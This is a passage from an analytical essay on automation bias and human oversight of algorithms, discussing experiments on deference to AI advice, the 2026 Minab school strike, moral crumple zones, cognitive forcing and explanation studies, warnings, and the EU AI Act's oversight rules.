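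In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. In that experiment, the researchers also varied whether the teacher with the negative prediction had a name suggesting a Dutch or a Moroccan background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched the stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence". This occurred with both the expert's and the algorithm's advice, with no significant difference between them.

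People who already lean towards a decision and take an algorithm's advice when it agrees with them aren't deferring to the machine in any strong sense. Still, the algorithm's advice may be more useful to them than a colleague's opinion, because an official who cites a score can seem impartial to others and perhaps to himself.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal broke. They too showed no general automation bias, but they didn't selectively follow advice that matched stereotypes either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible and would be encouraging, but they hadn't tested civil servants before the scandal, so these officials may already have behaved differently from the general public. The decisions were also hypothetical, with no real contracts at stake.

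### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though some other counts are higher. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations.

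American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses AI to combine intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. A thousand targets a day is about one every minute and a half, though many teams were working at once.

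The basic error seems to have been old. According to Just Security, the school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. It became separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, with its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target.

O'Connor summarises press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, explanations that don't fit together very well. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts responsible for target lists. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images, or simply searching the internet, would have revealed the school. The New York Times (2026)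 reported that officials investigating the strike also considered whether AI was at fault, but thought human error more likely.

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If the report is right, they accepted the database entries that gave them targets but dismissed the system's warnings about those entries, which is closer to selective adherence than to faith in machines.

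AI could still have contributed by speeding up the strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the people who review targets have very little time to do it. When software lets a military strike faster than its reviewers can check, whoever decides to use that speed also limits how much they can check. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse of automation, and it can happen even if nobody trusts the software very much.

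Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", June).

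The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this, but it had published no findings by 26 November 2026. Its investigators began interviewing service members in the spring. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes a CNN report that the military had put off a separate review of the intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site. In July the Democratic senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask why officials ignored an analyst's concerns and why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed.

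Press reports therefore provide fairly good evidence of stale data and ignored warnings, though much of it comes from anonymous sources. There is little evidence that anyone put too much faith in an AI's judgement about this building. Many people still blamed AI within days, as we would expect from Hidalgo's experiments, in which participants judged machines especially harshly when there was physical harm.

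### The nearest human

Institutions can evade responsibility by blaming the machine, but they often blame the human operator instead. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. An operator with limited control over the system takes the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

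One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light on the control panel indicated that it was shut. The light actually showed only that the system had sent the signal to shut it. The operators misjudged what was happening and made things worse, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. They would have had a much better chance of understanding the problem if the designers had connected the light to the valve itself.

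A person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure may still be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had left one person to monitor a system that rarely required her to intervene, a task people do badly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

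Horizon is a more extreme case than those Elish describes. The operators in her cases had some control over their machines, while postmasters could not inspect Horizon's workings, and Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without their knowledge. The Post Office protected Horizon's reputation at the expense of postmasters, who were closer to being the system's customers than its operators.

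A rule that requires human oversight can create a crumple zone if the human has neither the time nor the information to do the job. The Minab strike could also create one. Albergotti's sources may be right that analysts failed to update the list, but the analysts didn't choose how quickly to strike, and according to CNN, senior commanders bypassed the warnings.

### Awe or self-protection?

Institutions protected themselves in this way long before they had AI, as O'Connor's own comparison shows. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them as if to attack. The navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing. More deference to the machine might have saved everyone on board. American officials then said the ship had been in international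 waters, but it had been in Iranian waters.

So evasion doesn't depend on awe of machines, and there was little awe in most of these cases. It was clearest among the postmasters who suspected their own staff, and perhaps some of the investigators and jurors who took Horizon's figures at face value. Higher up, the motives were usually more ordinary. Ministers wanted savings, commanders wanted targets quickly, and the Post Office had spent heavily on a computer system and didn't want to hear that it was faulty. Nigel Railton, who now chairs the Post Office, said in its *We apologise unreservedly* that "lots of people made choices over two decades".

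The machines still made a difference. If a clerk had accused Jo Hamilton of losing £36,000, her lawyer could have asked him how he arrived at the figure, but nobody could question Horizon, and the law presumed that it was right. In Australia, automation made accusing someone so easy that the department could do it 20,000 times a week. Postman's official can say "The computer has determined" without believing it, as long as the person being told has no practical way to answer.

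The Post Office case is a problem for the worship argument's advice to hold on to human judgement. Many postmasters trusted their own count of the cash over the figure on the screen, but it didn't help them because the Post Office and the courts decided which figure to accept.

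## Can people learn to trust machines only as far as they deserve?

Misplaced trust in machines can change. In experiments, people follow fewer wrong answers when they have to think before seeing the machine's advice, or when they can easily check it. But some measures also make people reject good advice, and there is only weak evidence for making people aware of the problem, the one measure that European law mentions by name.

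Making people suspicious of a machine is easy, but suspicion alone also leads them to reject its right answers. A useful intervention makes people reject more of the wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. If they reject more of both, the intervention may only have lowered their trust.

### Deciding first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and pauses, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt hasty judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers of AI tools have borrowed them. They apply at the moment of decision, unlike advice to be careful given beforehand.

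*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three alternatives to showing people an AI's suggestion immediately. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

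| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its advice at once and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. But forcing hardly changed their accuracy over all the meals. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but the figures imply that it lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time (19 ÷ (19 + 5)). People did get better at telling good advice from bad, but a fairly accurate machine gives mostly good advice, so even a small drop in accuracy on those meals can cancel the gain.

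The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than simply waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction will probably remove the pause. Forcing also seemed to be less helpful for people who don't enjoy hard thinking, though they may need the help more.

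### How sure is the machine?

A machine can also display how likely it is to be right in each case. People could then rely on the answers with high probabilities and think harder about the others, which would improve what Lee and See call resolution. The probabilities have to be accurate, so answers marked 90% should be right about nine times in ten.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, suggests how much such a display could help. People judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 42 of them. The AI's confidence scores were unreliable, so the researchers corrected them beforehand. The AI was wrong about 1 of the 25 reviews with the highest corrected scores and 7 of the other 25.

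If someone accepted the 25 confident answers and judged the rest alone, with the 82% accuracy people had without AI, they would get about 44.5 reviews right (24 + 20.5), or 89%. People who saw the AI's answers and its confidence also averaged 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. But they may not have worked this way, and reviews that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too.

No group saw the AI's advice without its confidence, so the study can't show how much the display contributed. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a message that appeared when the AI's confidence was low made no significant difference. The review by Raees and Papangelis lists cognitive forcing among the measures that improved appropriate reliance and showing uncertainty among those that had no effect, though each entry rests on a single study. A confidence display requires almost no effort from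 users, which may be why it is easy to ignore. It also doesn't protect them from mistakes the machine makes with high confidence.

### When does an explanation help?

Designers hoped that people who could see a machine's reasons would notice when they were bad. Bansal and colleagues tested this on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law school admission test. For the reviews, the AI's explanation was a set of highlighted phrases. For the test questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

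Explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than the confidence display alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because the explanations persuaded them in both cases. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

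The researchers also tried giving people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, as intended, but they were no more accurate overall. The measure seems only to have lowered trust, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people what the right answer is.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations fail to reduce overreliance when checking one takes as much work as doing the task. For example, to check an AI's estimate of the calories in each ingredient of a meal, a person has to estimate them again. In five studies with 731 participants in total, an AI predicted which of four exits a maze led to and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted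 on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest (50 by 50 squares) it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more. A line on the maze, for example, is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right".

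This is good evidence that, at least with mazes, people's reliance on the AI depends more on effort than on reverence. If they had followed it out of awe, the size of the maze probably wouldn't have changed how much the highlighted route helped. The effort explanation also fits the finding that people who received payments and feedback rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers.

Of the measures in these trials, explanations that are easy to check seem most likely to bring people's trust in line with a machine's accuracy, because they let people see which answers are wrong. The maze was an ideal case, though, because every wrong answer had a visible fault. A chatbot that links to the sentence it relied on comes close to this for questions of fact. A program that predicts who will commit a crime can't offer anything similar, because nobody can check its predictions in advance.

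### Practice and accountability

Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. But in "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. The effect probably depends heavily on what people have to answer for. An official who must justify every override in writing, but never has to justify agreeing with the machine, will find it easier to agree.

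Training can include examples of the machine failing. In "Misuse of Automated Decision Aids" (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. The study is small, and more checking takes more time. Seeing failures could also make people trust a machine too little. Dietvorst's participants saw a model make mistakes and abandoned it, even though it performed better than they did. Trainees therefore need to learn how rare the machine's failures are as well as what they look like.

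### Does a warning help?

The easiest step is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments, and also tested whether people keep repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it.

Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. Participants first classified 60 pictures with an AI's suggestion above each one. The AI was right about 50 of them and wrong about all ten with one mixture, such as 40% dark cells and 60% light, so its errors were consistently biased. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI, including five with the mixture it had got wrong.

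In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the mixture that the AI got wrong:

| | With AI: warned | With AI: not warned | Afterwards: warned | Afterwards: not warned |
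|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 ("20% wrong") | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Experiment 2 | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Experiment 3 | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The third experiment also had a group who received the warning but never had the AI. They got only 4% of these pictures wrong in the first phase and 6% in the second. So the pictures were easy, and the AI caused most of the errors made by people who had it.

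The students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct fell in between, with 20% wrong during the AI phase and 13% afterwards. They were told the same thing as the "20% wrong" group, but worded more positively.

The evidence for warnings is weaker than it looks in the table. In the first experiment, the warned and unwarned groups differed clearly only in the second half of the AI phase, and not afterwards. In the third, they did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced how much bias carried over, because afterwards the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. That doesn't follow, because one group can differ significantly from those people and the other not, even when the two groups barely differ from each other.

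However, the warned group did better every time. Experiments 2 and 3 used the same warning, and a simple pooling of their results gives warned people an error rate of 24% with the AI and 14% afterwards, compared with 32% and 26% for unwarned people. A warning probably helps somewhat, and perhaps more once the AI's suggestion is no longer on the screen. In both of the first two experiments, the warning didn't seem to affect how people classified a new kind of picture, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells.

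When the AI was right, people who had been warned made hardly any more mistakes than others, so the warning doesn't seem to have made them reject good advice. But these participants could see the right answer for themselves. On a harder task, people told that one recommendation in five is wrong still don't know which one. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and others in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

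### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Providers must supply each system in a way that lets its overseers understand what it can and can't do. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must also be able to keep in mind that people may rely on the system too much or without thinking. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, the term Mosier and Skitka used in their studies of pilots and students.

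The requirement isn't in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

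The AI Act's awareness requirement is modest. In the first of the experiments on warnings, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate best, at 22% when the true figure was 17%, but they also followed its wrong advice most often. Skitka did reduce commission errors by explaining automation bias to her students, which is closer to the awareness the Act requires. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law puts the duty on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can explain automation bias well but has little say over how much time an employer gives reviewers for each case.

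### Can people do the job?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and finds that they depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's errors. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, but still rely on those staff to correct them. The evidence Green reviews suggests that people mostly can't. They tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, explanations can make them accept more wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

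Green argues that promising a human check does harm, because it makes a bad system seem safe to use and shifts the blame to whoever does the checking. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the software, although Green reports that the chief had admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time. Almost any human check would improve on such a system, but the check also made the software seem usable.

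Green's other main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending. The court was reassured that the judge in the case would have passed the same sentence without it. Green points out that such a program is useful only if it changes some decisions, and then it has the influence that worried the court.

Green's claim that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own is too general, since checking a highlighted route through a large maze was much easier than finding one. The claim is more convincing for predictions about people, where a reviewer has nothing definite to check. His evidence also concerns people on average, and one judge in ten did better than the bail algorithm when overriding it. Green accepts that better designs, such as cognitive forcing, could improve oversight,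 but says that how much they could improve it is an open question.

Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides accuracy. A person with a false Robodebt bill needed an official who would listen and could cancel it. This doesn't really conflict with Green, who objects to relying on human judgement when the algorithm produces its result. An appeal comes later, and the person appealing usually has information that was missing from the machine's data.

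The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that human overseers of AI are unreliable but would still keep them. In "Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence" (2023), he proposes designing oversight the way democracies design government, on the assumption that the people in charge may be incompetent or have bad incentives.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. This might have stopped Robodebt, whose averaging method would have been hard to defend in public. But the existing human process would not have to pass the same test, and Meehl's comparisons suggest that it is often worse than an algorithm. An agency that couldn't show that its human oversight works might go back to unaided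 officials who make more mistakes. Requiring the same evidence for the algorithm and the existing process would be fairer.

That evidence need not be hard to collect. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. An agency could similarly mix cases with known answers into its reviewers' work, then measure how often they correct the machine's wrong recommendations and how often they overturn its right ones. Those two rates determine whether review does more good than harm. The planted errors would also give reviewers a reason to keep checking a machine that seldom fails, although the test can only cover kinds of error that someone has already thought of.
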